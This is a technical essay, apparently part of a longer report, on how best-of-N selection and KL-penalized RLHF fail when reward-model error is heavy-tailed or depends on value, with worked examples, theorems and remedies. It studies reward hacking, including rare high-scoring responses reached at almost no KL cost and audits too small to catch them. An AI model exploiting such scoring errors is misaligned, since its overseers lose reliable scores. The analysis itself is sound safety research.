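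A further defense of the theorems is that independence concerns how often errors occur among good and bad options, not what causes them. Even if a reward model gives an answer the same score every time, its error varies from one answer to another, and this variation is the "noise". If manipulative passages were equally common and equally effective in good and bad proposals, their effect on the ratings would be error independent of quality. However, a proposal that depends on manipulation to get a high rating is probably worse than average.

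Of the two main theorems, the objection also matters more for the one showing that light-tailed error gives unlimited value, because that favourable result relies on independence. The theorem that heavy-tailed error can cancel all the benefit of selection remains informative, because it holds even though independence is a favourable assumption that rules out results worse than random.

### A rare region with noisier scores

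An unfamiliar domain may only produce occasional large errors. If so, the tail of the error distribution would describe it well enough. A model with two regions can test this. True value V is a standard Gaussian, and the error is ordinarily Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. One option in 10,000 lies in an odd region, where the error has a standard deviation of 5. At first, options in the odd region are as good on average as any others, so error is still independent of true value.

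The odd region has almost no effect on the usual measures of accuracy. It lowers the correlation between score and value from 0.7071 to 0.7067. The table shows how it affects best-of-N selection, both in this version and in a second one where options in the odd region are worth 3 less on average.

| Number of options | Expected number in odd region | Selected value, no odd region | Selected value, odd region of average worth | Selected value, odd region worth 3 less |
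|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 3.4 | 0.5 | −2.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 3.7 | 0.6 | −2.4 |

When the odd region is of average worth, the value of the selected option peaks at about 2.4 near 6,000 options and then falls steeply. Among a million options, the highest score averages 12.8 in the odd region and 6.9 among ordinary options, so the winner almost always comes from the odd region. Error variance there is 25 times the variance of value, so under the Gaussian formula an odd option with score u has an expected value of u/26. The winner is therefore worth about 12.8/26, or 0.5.

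The share of odd options rises over a narrow range of scores, from less than 1% at a score of 5 to about half at 6.7 and nearly 99% at 8.

The combined error is still light-tailed and meets the condition of Kwa and colleagues' theorem, so the selected value must eventually grow without limit. But it needs about 30 billion options to reach 1, and more than 10³⁸ to regain its earlier peak.

In this version, the error distribution does explain the whole failure, but knowing that it is light-tailed helps little. The hazard slope is more informative. It rises to nearly 4 at an error of about 4, drops to 0.25 by an error of 6, and then climbs again at a twenty-fifth of its original rate. Someone who could measure the slope over that range could predict the decline. An audit of a thousand random options would probably miss it, since there is a 90% chance that none of them would be odd.

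### The same errors with worse options

Unlike the options in this odd region, the smiling replicas are also worth less than what they replace. In the last column of the table, V in the odd region is Gaussian with mean −3 and the same standard deviation of 1, and nothing else changes.

At 10,000 options, the selected value is slightly higher than in the first version because odd options now have lower scores and win less often. At a million options, an odd option still wins more than 90% of the time, and those winners are worth about −2.5 on average. The selected value overall is −2.0, far below the zero or so of a random option. The selected value must eventually rise without limit here too, but getting back to zero would take around 10⁵⁶ options.

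Both versions have the same error distribution, in which one error in 10,000 comes from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 and the rest come from one with a standard deviation of 1. Even someone who knew this distribution, including its tail, could not tell whether a search of a million options would return something slightly better than average or much worse than average. That depends on how good the options with large errors are, which is the dependence between error and value that the reviewer had in mind.

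The reviewer also notes that the essay never discusses what the distribution over options means. This matters because the tail of the error depends partly on where the options come from. Suppose a new generator produces odd options of average worth once in 100 draws instead of once in 10,000, while the scoring model stays the same. The best-scoring of 1,000 options is then worth about 0.7 instead of 2.3. A language model trained to score highly could change in this way, as could a proposal writer who gets better at manipulation. Error measurements made on the old source would then be out of date.

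### A line fitted to a curve

Model insufficiency can cause harm with no noise at all. Let a single number x describe each option, let x follow a standard Gaussian among the options that the source produces, and let the true value be

V = x − x²/10.

The straight line that best fits these options is U = x − 0.1, so the error is x²/10 − 0.1. This error averages zero and has a light tail that decays roughly like an exponential with rate 5. The correlation between score and value is 0.99.

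Best-of-N selection works well here. The winner of 1,000 options is worth 2.18 on average and the winner of a million is worth 2.49, just below the maximum of 2.5 at x = 5. Value is negative only when x is below 0 or above 10. Fewer than one option in 10²³ has x above 10, so no realistic search by sampling would find one.

By contrast, an optimizer that can set x directly could follow the slope of the score upwards, as gradient ascent does, and reach x = 20 in a few steps. The score there is 19.9 and the true value is −20. This failure can't be predicted from the tail of the error or the correlation, because both describe the options that the source produces, and the source is very unlikely to produce x = 20.

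Fitting a curve instead of a line would help, but the curve could still be far off at extreme values of x. If each observed value includes noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 1,250 ordinary options are enough to estimate the coefficient of x² with a standard error of 0.02. An error of that size changes the predicted value by only 0.08 at x = 2, but by 8 at x = 20. If the regime changes, so that a different process operates beyond the boundary, no amount of data from the ordinary side would reveal the relation on the other side.

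### Knowing where the model was fitted

A measured error tail can therefore capture an extremal failure if the options that cause it appear in the measurements, the optimizer keeps drawing from the same source, and large errors are no more common among bad options than good ones. The region of odd options with average true value meets these conditions if the audit is large enough. If odd options are also worse than average, capturing the failure requires measuring their true values as well as their errors. If the optimizer can go beyond the range of options that the source produces, it also requires knowing where that range ends.

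Knowing which options are unfamiliar can help more than knowing the size of their errors. In the two-region model, an optimizer that could identify every odd option could discard them all. It would lose about 100 of a million options, and the selected value would return to 3.4, whether the odd options were average or bad.

Recognizing only most of the odd options is much less effective. If a detector caught 90% of them in the version where they have average worth, about 10 would remain among the million. One of those would still have the top score more than half the time, and the selected value would be only about 1.65. The detector would also have to work on the odd options with the highest scores, since those are the ones likely to be selected.

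## How many options can be compared before true value falls

The limit theorems describe what happens as the number of options grows to infinity, but a real optimizer compares a finite number, such as 16, 1,000 or a million. Predicting the winner's true value requires knowing how true value varies with the score and how often the top score among that many options falls in each part of the score range.

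### An exact formula

Khalaf and colleagues simplify the problem by replacing each score with its quantile u, the fraction of all options that score lower. Let Q(u) be the average true value of the options at quantile u, and let S(N) be the selected value for best-of-N. Then

S(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

The score quantile of a randomly drawn option is uniform between 0 and 1 for any score distribution without ties. An option at quantile u outscores one random rival with probability u, and all N − 1 independent rivals with probability u^(N−1). Any of the N options can be the winner, so the winner's quantile has density N·u^(N−1). A winner at quantile u has an average true value of Q(u).

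The formula holds for any errors, including those that are heavy-tailed or depend on true value. These properties affect best-of-N only through Q.

A similar formula works for a finite test. Suppose someone has K options with known scores and known true values, and ranks them by score from 1 (lowest) to K. If we draw N of them at random without replacement, the option of rank j has the highest score with probability

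C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(K, N),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Weighting the true values by these probabilities gives the selected value for every N up to K, so one set of 512 options provides estimates for all smaller searches.

### What one more option adds

An extra option changes the result only if it outscores the current winner. Gui and colleagues use this to show that

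S(N + 1) − S(N) = ∫ u^N · (1 − u) dQ(u).

Here dQ(u) is the change in Q at quantile u. The weight u^N·(1 − u) is the probability that the first N options all fall below u and the new one lands above it. When this happens, the winner moves past u, and the change in value at u is added to the total. The weight is largest at u = N/(N + 1), which is about 0.99 for N = 100, so whether a 101st option helps depends mostly on whether Q rises or falls within the top few percent of scores.

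If Q rises with a constant slope c, the extra option adds c/((N + 1)(N + 2)). This gain shrinks so quickly as N grows that even a rare defect can outweigh it.

For example, suppose that Q(u) = u for the lower 99% of scores and that the top 1% are worthless. The formula gives

S(N) = N/(N + 1) · 0.99^(N+1).

The selected value rises from 0.49 for a single option to a maximum of 0.81 for 9 or 10 options. It then falls, and from 69 options onwards it is lower than for a random pick. The decline begins well before 100 options, the point at which the sample typically contains one worthless top scorer, because an eleventh option adds less than 0.008 to the winner's value when no worthless option wins, but makes a worthless winner 0.009 more likely. If the worthless share is δ instead of 1%, the decline begins at about 1/√δ options, which is about 100 options when one in 10,000 is worthless.

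The first example in this report behaves the same way. In that example, 1% of options were worth −5 but scored 10. The true value of the selected option peaks when 8 options are compared, even though only 8% of samples that size contain a faulty option.

Khalaf and colleagues find the peak by treating N as a continuous number and setting the derivative of S(N) to zero, which gives

∫ Q(u) · (1 + N·ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0.

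In the example where the top 1% is worthless, the solution is N ≈ 9.5. Solving the equation in practice requires the true values of a sample of options, because Q is otherwise unknown.

### The curve cannot turn more often than Q

Gui and colleagues prove that S(N) changes direction no more often than Q does. If Q never falls, adding options never lowers S(N). If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, S(N) also has at most one peak, and once an extra option fails to raise S(N), no later option will.

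In the single-peak case, Q rises up to quantile c and falls after it. Dividing the formula for one more option by c^N keeps its sign and changes the weight to (u/c)^N·(1 − u). As N grows, this weight shrinks or stays the same where Q is rising, because u is at most c there, and grows where Q is falling. The gains therefore shrink relative to the losses with each added option, so the net effect of adding an option can switch from gain to loss only once.

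We repeat this step for a Q with k turns. Let c now be the last turn, and treat N as continuous. We again divide by c^N, then differentiate with respect to N, which multiplies the integrand by ln(u/c). This factor is negative below c and positive above it, so it flips the sign of every change in Q below c and keeps the signs above c the same. This removes the turn at c and leaves the other k − 1. By induction, the derivative is zero at most k − 1 times. By Rolle's theorem, the derivative of a smooth function has a zero between any two zeros of the function, so the original expression is zero at most k times.

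Khalaf and colleagues state a stronger result, that for any bounded, non-negative true value S(N) either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. This is false without a condition on Q. Suppose options are worth 1 if their quantile is between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.999, and nothing otherwise. Then

S(N) = 0.9^N − 0.5^N + 1 − 0.999^N.

This rises to 0.61 at 3 options, falls to 0.05 at about 45, then climbs to 0.63 at 1,000 and nearly 1 at 10,000. The result does hold if Q itself changes direction at most once.

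Averaging over different kinds of prompts can also create turns. When a language model answers both easy and hard prompts, Q may peak at a different quantile for each kind. The average Q can then have several peaks, even though the curve for each kind has only one. The theorem then applies to the average curve, and the N that is best on average may suit neither kind of prompt.

### Defects that a test cannot reveal

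Suppose two scoring models have the same Q except in the top fraction δ of scores. Best-of-N can return different average values for the two only when the winner comes from that top fraction, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − δ)^N. Gui and colleagues conclude that the two selected values differ by at most

R · (1 − (1 − δ)^N) ≤ R·N·δ,

where R is the range of possible true values. A similar bound holds if the model scores a random fraction δ of options wrongly, in any way at all, because the choice is unaffected unless the sample includes one of them.

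Suppose value keeps rising in a test of up to 512 options per prompt. A defect in the top 1 in 100,000 scores would change each measured average by at most 512/100,000 of the range, or about 0.5%, which few tests could detect. In a search of a million options, the winner would come from the defective part more than 99.99% of the time. Gui and colleagues prove that for any curve measured up to K options and any margin of error, another curve fits the measurements within that margin but eventually returns to the average.

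A test on K options cannot show that true value keeps rising beyond K, but it does limit how much value can fall when options are added. The winner among N options is one of the first K with probability K/N, so going from K to N options changes the winner's average true value by at most 1 − K/N of the range of possible values. This limit is about 9% of the range with 10% more options and 50% with twice as many. The cautious approach is to stay within the tested sizes. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) chooses N only from a fixed grid of candidate sizes, and one of its two rules uses a single option if the data do not support any improvement.

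A small average error does little to prevent a bad choice, because all of the error could be in a few options. Let r be the root-mean-square error of the scores. If all of the error falls on a fraction 3/N of the options, each of those can be wrong by r·√(N/3), and a sample of N has a more than 95% chance of including at least one of them. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar construction to show that best-of-N can fall short of a better policy by about 0.17·r·√N. For values between 0 and 1 and r = 0.01, the possible shortfall is about 0.017 with 100 options and 0.17 with 10,000.

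### How fast value approaches its limit

If error is independent of true value and true value is bounded, the tail of the error determines both the limit that the selected option's true value approaches and how many options it takes to get near that limit.

**Power-law error.** As noted earlier, expected value at a high score s exceeds the average by about (a + 1)·var(V)/s for tail index a. The winner's score is close to x(N), the level that one error in N exceeds. Averaging over the winner's possible quantiles gives

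S(N) ≈ E[V] + (a + 1) · Γ(1 + 1/a) · var(V) / x(N).

The gamma function Γ contributes a factor between 0.88 and 1 when a is at least 1. Because x(N) grows like N^(1/a), the advantage over a random pick shrinks like N^(−1/a), and halving it takes 2^a times as many options. The advantage therefore shrinks faster when tails are heavier. Halving it takes 8 times as many options when the tail index a is 3, but about a billion times as many when a is 30.

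Gui and colleagues compared this formula with exact results for an even mix of good and bad options, with Student-t error with 3 degrees of freedom. The true advantage was 81% of the predicted advantage at 100 options, 95% at 1,000 and 99% at 10,000.

With **exponential error**, expected true value is constant above some score. The top-scoring option's expected value therefore differs from that constant only if no option in the sample scores that high, and the probability of this shrinks geometrically as the number of options grows. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example with rate 10, a tenth of all options score in the flat region. With 50 options, the chance that none of them does is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so comparing more options gains almost nothing.

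With **Gaussian error**, the true value of the top-scoring option keeps rising as the number of options, N, grows, but slowly. If true value is also Gaussian, the selected option's true value grows like √(2 ln N), so doubling it means raising N to roughly the fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million. If true value has a maximum, the selected option's true value slowly approaches it. When true values are spread evenly up to the maximum, the remaining gap is about σ/√(2 ln N), where σ is the standard deviation of the error. If every option is either good or bad, the share of bad winners falls roughly like exp(−√(2 ln N)/σ), which is slower than any power of N.

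The table shows the chance that the winner is good when half of all options are, with the same three errors as before.

| Number of options | Gaussian error, variance 1 | Laplace error, scale 1 | Student-t error, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 83% | 73% | 72% |
| 100 | 94% | 73% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 73% | 58% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.4% | 73% | 51% |

With ten options, Laplace and Student-t errors produce nearly indistinguishable results. Gui and colleagues calculated that the best number of options in the Student-t case is 11. It is 5 with 1 degree of freedom and between 22 and 24 with 5 degrees of freedom. Tripling the size of the errors barely changed these numbers.

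The quantile c at which Q turns gives a rough estimate of where the peak falls. The weight on that quantile is greatest when N = c/(1 − c), which is about one over the share of options that score above the turn. For the three Student-t errors, this gives 4, 11 and 26. The estimate works for these gradual turns but fails when Q drops abruptly. In the example with the worthless top 1%, it gives 99 options, but the true peak is at 9 or 10.

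### Simulations with up to 512 options

Gui and colleagues ran simulations to test how soon the limits matter. They generated 20,000 sets of 512 options for each combination of error distribution and correlation between score and value. They counted a drop from the peak to 512 options as a decline only if it was statistically significant after allowing for their having located the peak in the same data.

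With uniformly distributed true value, Student-t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom produced a decline at all six correlations, while those with 30 did not. With 10 degrees of freedom, no decline reached significance. The results differ because the factor N^(−1/a) falls faster when there are fewer degrees of freedom. At 512 options, it is 0.08 for 2.5 degrees of freedom and 0.81 for 30.

A more accurate score delayed the decline and made it smaller. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, true value peaked at 12 options when the correlation was 0.5 and at 32 when it was 0.95, and the drop shrank from 0.50 to 0.30. With 6 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the drop was only 0.02 and the peak came at 128 options, so a test that stopped at 100 options would have shown only improvement.

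The distribution of true value also affected how often a decline appeared. Across nine kinds of error and six correlations, true value declined in 24 of 54 combinations when it was uniform, 28 when it was either good or bad, and 17 when it was Gaussian. Gaussian value has no maximum, so excellent options compete with large errors for longer as more options are compared.

The declines came much earlier when the spread of Gaussian error was largest for the worst options. At correlations of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the true value of the selected option peaked at 4, 6, 12 and 32 options, respectively. All of these simulations draw errors from known distributions, so they provide little evidence about which kind of error a real reward model has.

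### Selection fractions for power-law error

El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for people who know only the correlation ρ between score and value across all options. It applies when value is bounded and the error is independent and follows a power law. The error's standard deviation, divided by that of the value, is

ε = √(1/ρ² − 1),

and they warn that keeping a smaller fraction of options than ε can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, they put this fraction at about 49%, which corresponds to choosing between just two options. At 0.99 it is 14%. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

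These numbers are too strict. For small errors, we can work out the best fraction directly. Let true value be uniform between 0 and 1, and set the threshold at 1 + d, where d is no larger than the smallest possible error. An option whose value falls short of the maximum by w passes if w is less than X − d. For a given error X, a share X − d of options therefore passes, and their shortfalls contribute (X − d)²/2. Averaging over the errors, the fraction kept is α = E[X] − d, and the average shortfall among the options kept is

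(var(X) + α²) / (2α).

This is smallest when α equals the standard deviation of the error. (The calculation ignores the rare errors so large that an option of any value would pass.)

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's ε is this standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the value, which is 1/√12 for a uniform distribution. As in their exponential example, their rule treats the value's standard deviation as 1, which makes the fraction √12 (about 3.5) times too large. The corrected fractions are about 14% at a correlation of 0.9 and 4% at 0.99. With a tail index of 3 and a correlation of 0.9, the errors are not that small, and the best choice by exact calculation is the top 12%. Those options have an average value of 0.89, compared with 0.74 for the top 49%.

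Even the corrected rule applies only when value is spread evenly up to a maximum. When value also follows a power law, many more options can sometimes be compared before true value falls. In the example that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, ε is 1/256, but the correlation between score and true value becomes clearly negative only among the top one in four million options.

Dependent errors can also make the rule too lenient. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm with one adjustable setting and scored each setting with a measure that underestimated how addictive the content would be. The score and the true value had a correlation of 0.8. Among 100,000 settings, the highest true value was 56,539, but the top-scoring setting had a true value of 986.

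### When wrong answers catch up with right ones

For problems with definite answers, Yano and colleagues estimate the number of options at which the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one. The estimate is for their reward-hacking phase, where right answers have the higher mean score (μ₁ > μ₀) but wrong answers have the larger spread (σ₀ > σ₁). Setting the two approximate maxima equal,

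μ₁ + σ₁√(2 ln N) = μ₀ + σ₀√(2 ln N),

and solving for N gives

N\* = exp[(μ₁ − μ₀)² / (2(σ₀ − σ₁)²)].

Suppose right answers have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and wrong answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. The means differ by 2 and the standard deviations by 0.5, so √(2 ln N) must equal 4 and N\* is e⁸, or about 3,000. The exponent depends on the square of the ratio between these differences, so N\* is very sensitive to measurement error. Changing the wrong answers' standard deviation to 1.4 would raise N\* to about 270,000, and changing it to 1.6 would lower N\* to about 260.

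Yano and colleagues describe N\* as a rough scale for the crossover, not the best number of options, although they report that the two agreed well in their synthetic tests. In this example the two are far apart. If half of all answers are right, the success rate peaks at 87% with about 25 options. It falls to 78% at 1,000 options and 72% at 3,000, and returns to 50% only at nearly 50,000.

The mismatch has two causes. The decline begins when higher scores start to favour wrong answers, which happens long before wrong answers get the top score half the time. The approximation √(2 ln N) also overstates the largest of N Gaussian draws. At N = 3,000 it gives 4.0, while the level that one draw in 3,000 exceeds is 3.4. The crossover therefore comes later than the formula predicts.

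The turn in Q gives a better estimate of the peak. With these Gaussian scores, the log-odds that an answer is right are highest at a score of

(μ₁σ₀² − μ₀σ₁²) / (σ₀² − σ₁²),

which is 3.6 here. About 3.1% of answers score above 3.6, so the rough estimate of one over that share is 32 options, reasonably close to the true peak at 25. If only a tenth of answers were right, the turn would stay at 3.6, but just 1.3% of answers would score above it and the estimate would rise to about 80.

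## Limiting how far the optimizer moves from a baseline

Best-of-N leaves the source of options unchanged, but training a language model on a score changes the source itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's choices between responses, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Trained for long enough, the model may write responses that it would almost never have produced before. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, or baseline, and maximize

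E[U] − β · KL(new model ‖ baseline).

The KL divergence is the average, over the new model's responses, of the log ratio of each response's probability under the new model to its probability under the baseline. It is infinite if the new model ever writes a response that the baseline never writes. If the new model only stops writing half of the baseline's responses, the divergence is just ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

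Developers keep the optimizer close to the baseline in the hope that a reward model trained on the baseline's responses has small errors on similar ones, which would keep its scores trustworthy. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that the penalty for moving away from the baseline also slows training, and that some recent projects dropped it for tasks where a fixed rule checks the answer. They warn that dropping it risks reward hacking when the score comes from a learned reward model or an LLM judge. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a faulty score without fixing it.

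### Enormous scores at almost no cost

Even limiting how far the optimizer moves from the baseline can fail when scores are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that if baseline scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any M and any ε > 0, some other distribution of scores has a mean above M and a KL divergence from the baseline below ε.

To construct it, let q be the baseline's probability of scoring above t, and raise this probability to p = c/t for some constant c. We scale up all scores above t by the same factor and scale down the rest, so the divergence has only two terms:

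KL = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

For large t, p exceeds q, so the second term is negative. The first term is at most p·ln(1/q) = c·ln(1/q)/t. With a heavy tail, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than any positive multiple of t, so the KL divergence goes to zero. But the mean score rises by at least about p·t = c, and we can make c as large as we like.

Suppose the baseline's scores exceed t with probability t^(−3), so they exceed 1,000,000 with probability 10^(−18). Raising that probability to 0.00001 adds at least 10 to the mean score (about 15, because scores above t average 1.5t). This requires a KL divergence from the baseline of about 0.00001 · ln(10^13), or 0.0003 nats. Raising the probability of scores above a billion to 10^(−8) would add just as much with a divergence of about 0.0000004 nats. In contrast, raising the mean by 10 requires at least 7.6 nats if the baseline's scores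 are exponential with mean 1, and 50 nats if they are standard Gaussian.

Theorem 3 extends the result to language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given any distribution over complete responses, we can set the probability of each next token to its conditional probability under that distribution, given the tokens before it. The model then produces responses with exactly that distribution, and the penalties for the individual tokens add up to the penalty for the whole response.

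True value barely moves under such a model if its own tails are light. By Theorem 2, the rise in a light-tailed quantity's mean goes to zero as the KL divergence does. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that if a quantity has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, its mean changes by at most √(2σ²·KL). If true value is a standard Gaussian, a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats changes its mean by less than 0.025, while the mean score rises by 15. These results hold whether or not the error is independent of true value.

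If true value has a heavy lower tail, the outcome can be much worse than no improvement. The construction in Theorem 1 also applies to losses, so a model could make disasters frequent enough to lower expected value by any amount, again with almost no KL divergence from the baseline.

### Existence is not discovery

Theorems 1 and 3 show that such models exist but do not show that training must find one. With heavy-tailed scores, the penalized objective has no maximum, so the result depends on the path training takes. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and divergence both grow, in which case true value could grow too. Also, a model with a limited response length has finitely many responses and therefore a highest score, so the tail can be heavy only up to that score.

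In the example, the baseline scores above 1,000,000 once in 10^18 responses. Sampling during training would never produce such a response directly, so training would have to reach it through responses with intermediate scores. A commenter on the post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* objected that this would expose the failure, since scores large enough to change the model should stand out as outliers. The person who replied conceded the point for this kind of training but was concerned about future methods that optimize better or hide their intermediate steps. The objection also depends on someone checking the scores, because a person who read only a few hundred responses would almost certainly miss a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000.

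The danger is greater if developers fix the KL divergence instead of the penalty coefficient β, for example by adjusting β to hold the divergence near a target. With a divergence of one nat, the mean of a standard Gaussian true value can rise by at most 1.4, but the mean of a power-law error can rise without limit. An optimizer that maximizes only their sum gains more by using nearly all of the divergence to increase the error.

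### When the penalized optimum improves true value

If the errors are light enough, the penalized objective has a single optimum, and we can write it down. Let Z = E[e^(U/β)] under the baseline, and suppose that Z is finite. Let q\* be the distribution that multiplies the baseline's probability of each response by e^(U/β)/Z. Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives, for any distribution q,

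E_q[U] − β·KL(q ‖ baseline) = β·ln Z − β·KL(q ‖ q\*).

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so q\* is the unique maximizer. Dymetman (2026) derives the result this way in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* and states that Z must be finite.

Now suppose that the error is independent of true value, and that E[e^(X/β)] and E[e^(V/β)] are finite for every β > 0. Since

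e^(U/β) = e^(V/β) · e^(X/β),

the optimum reweights value and error separately. Each true value v gets a weight proportional to e^(v/β), whatever the distribution of the error. This is the exponential tilting from the plateau formula, with 1/β in place of the hazard slope. Expected true value therefore rises steadily as β falls, and it approaches the maximum of V, or infinity if V has none.

*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) gives an identity that also holds for dependent error. As 1/β increases, the mean of any quantity changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the score.

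When value and error are both standard Gaussians, the penalized optimum has an expected value of 1/β and a KL divergence of 1/β² from the baseline. Best-of-1,000 sampling has a divergence of 5.9 nats and an expected value of 2.29. At the same divergence, the penalized optimum has an expected value of 2.43.

But value can be guaranteed to rise and still rise inefficiently. The table compares the two methods at equal KL divergence in the earlier example, where one option in 10,000 is odd, with average value but much larger errors.

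| Number of options | KL divergence, in nats | Value under best-of-N | Value at the penalized optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 0.87 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 0.5 | 0.91 |

The penalized optimum never declines, but at modest budgets it is much worse than picking the best of a sample. A sample of 100 options has only a 1% chance of including an odd one, while the penalized optimum at 3.6 nats already produces odd options a fifth of the time, because exponential weighting amplifies the odd region's huge scores from the start.

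If the odd options are worth 3 less than the others, error depends on value and the guarantee fails. Expected value is then 0.73 at β = 1.2, −0.34 at β = 1 and −1.6 at β = 0.9, so relaxing the penalty slightly can turn a clear gain into a serious loss.

### Where Theorem 4 fails

Kwa and colleagues state the favourable result more broadly in their Theorem 4. They conclude that the optimum's expected value goes to infinity as β goes to zero whenever value and error are independent and light-tailed, V is unbounded, and U is continuous. The proof assumes that an optimum exists for every β, but with exponential error some values of β have no optimum.

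Let the error be exponential with mean 1. Then E[e^(X/β)] is infinite whenever β is 1 or less. We can see directly what goes wrong by leaving V alone and replacing the error with an exponential of mean m. This raises the mean score by m − 1 and costs m − 1 − ln m nats, so the penalized objective changes by

(1 − β)(m − 1) + β·ln m.

At β ≤ 1, this grows without limit as m grows. The optimizer can always improve the objective by adding error, without improving true value.

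No optimum exists when β is below 1. Above 1, an optimum can exist, and it reweights the distribution of V by e^(V/β). As β falls towards 1, the expected value approaches E[V·e^V]/E[e^V], if that is finite. For bounded V, this limit equals the plateau that best-of-N reaches with the same error. If good and bad options start out equally likely, the share of good options at the penalized optimum can approach 73% but never reach it.

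Mroueh's bounds show why the penalty can fail below a particular strength. For Gaussian-like tails, the possible gain in score grows like the square root of the KL divergence, so a penalty of β·KL eventually outweighs it for any β > 0. For tails like the exponential's, the bound has an additional term, c·KL, with c = 1 in this example, so the penalty outweighs that term only if β exceeds 1. Theorem 4 becomes correct if we require all the exponential moments to be finite, as in the derivation above.

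### What keeps best-of-N in check

The KL divergence of best-of-N is at most

ln N − (N − 1)/N.

When scores have no ties, this formula gives the divergence between the winner's quantile and that of a random option. Earlier papers treated it as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound for models with finitely many responses. For instance, if a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, however large N is.

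Best-of-N restrains the score because it cannot make any response more than N times as likely as before. Its limit on KL divergence is not enough, since by Theorem 1 the score can be arbitrarily high at almost no divergence. With Pareto scores of tail index 3 and minimum 1, best-of-1,000 raises the mean from 1.5 to about 13.5, with a KL divergence of 5.9 nats. The model with rare enormous scores gained more with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats, by making some responses 10^13 times as likely.

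*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests limiting this ratio directly. If no response may become more than R times as likely as it was under the baseline, the optimizer gets the highest mean score by keeping only the top-scoring 1/R of responses. This is threshold selection, so R must not be too large when the error is heavy-tailed and independent.

Another option is to replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large probability ratios more heavily. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average ratio of new to baseline probability, over responses from the new model. For the model with rare enormous scores, it is about 18 nats, compared with 0.0003 nats for the KL divergence.

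Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that a fixed Rényi budget of any order above 1 limits the gain in score. They assume that for some θ > 0 and K > 0,

Pr(|U| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−(t/K)^θ).

Under this assumption, the gain from best-of-N is at most of order (ln N)^(1/θ). For a heavy tail with θ = 1/2, going from 1,000 options to a million quadruples (ln N)^(1/θ).

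The assumption excludes power laws, as well as the log-normal, because their tails eventually exceed any bound of this form. Power-law scores also break the conclusion: the best of N Pareto scores grows like N^(1/a), which outpaces every power of ln N. (A Rényi budget still helps against some power laws. If scores have a finite variance, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how far their mean can rise under a fixed budget of order 2.)

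These bounds limit the score but don't show whether true value improves. Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-N avoids "severe catastrophic Goodhart behavior" under their assumption, by which they mean only that the score cannot explode. The assumption holds when true value is Gaussian and an independent error has a tail like exp(−√t), yet the selected option's true value still returns to the average as N grows.

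Their evidence about true value comes from experiments. They made a small reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising their magnitudes to powers of up to 10, trained a language model on them, and used a larger reward model as a stand-in for true value. The larger model's score rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but typically rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties. The transformation keeps the order of the scores, so it affects only methods that respond to their size. It doesn't affect best-of-N, which uses only their order.

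Mroueh extends a best-of-N bound to true value, but assumes that no score is wrong by more than a fixed amount, which rules out heavy-tailed error. Even then, the result is only an upper bound on the improvement and doesn't guarantee any. Theory for training with a KL penalty has a similar gap. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work.

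### Bounding or clipping the score

A simpler remedy is to cap the score, so that any score above some level B counts as B. The penalized objective then has an optimum for every β, however heavy the error's tail is. As β goes to zero, this optimum approaches the baseline restricted to responses that score at least B, so the cap acts as a threshold.

In the earlier example with uniform true value and small Pareto errors, as the developer weakens the penalty toward zero, the average true value approaches 0.92 if the score is capped at 1.07, but only about 0.53 if it is capped at 10. A cap also doesn't filter out bad options whose scores reach it. If the developer removes the penalty altogether, all options at the cap are scored equally, so training could settle on the worst of them.

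The cap has to apply to each score rather than to the average. Kwa and colleagues point out that if developers cap the mean score and then subtract the KL divergence, a model can bring the capped mean close to its ceiling through rare, enormous scores while adding almost no KL divergence. Near-optimal models then have about the same true value as the baseline.

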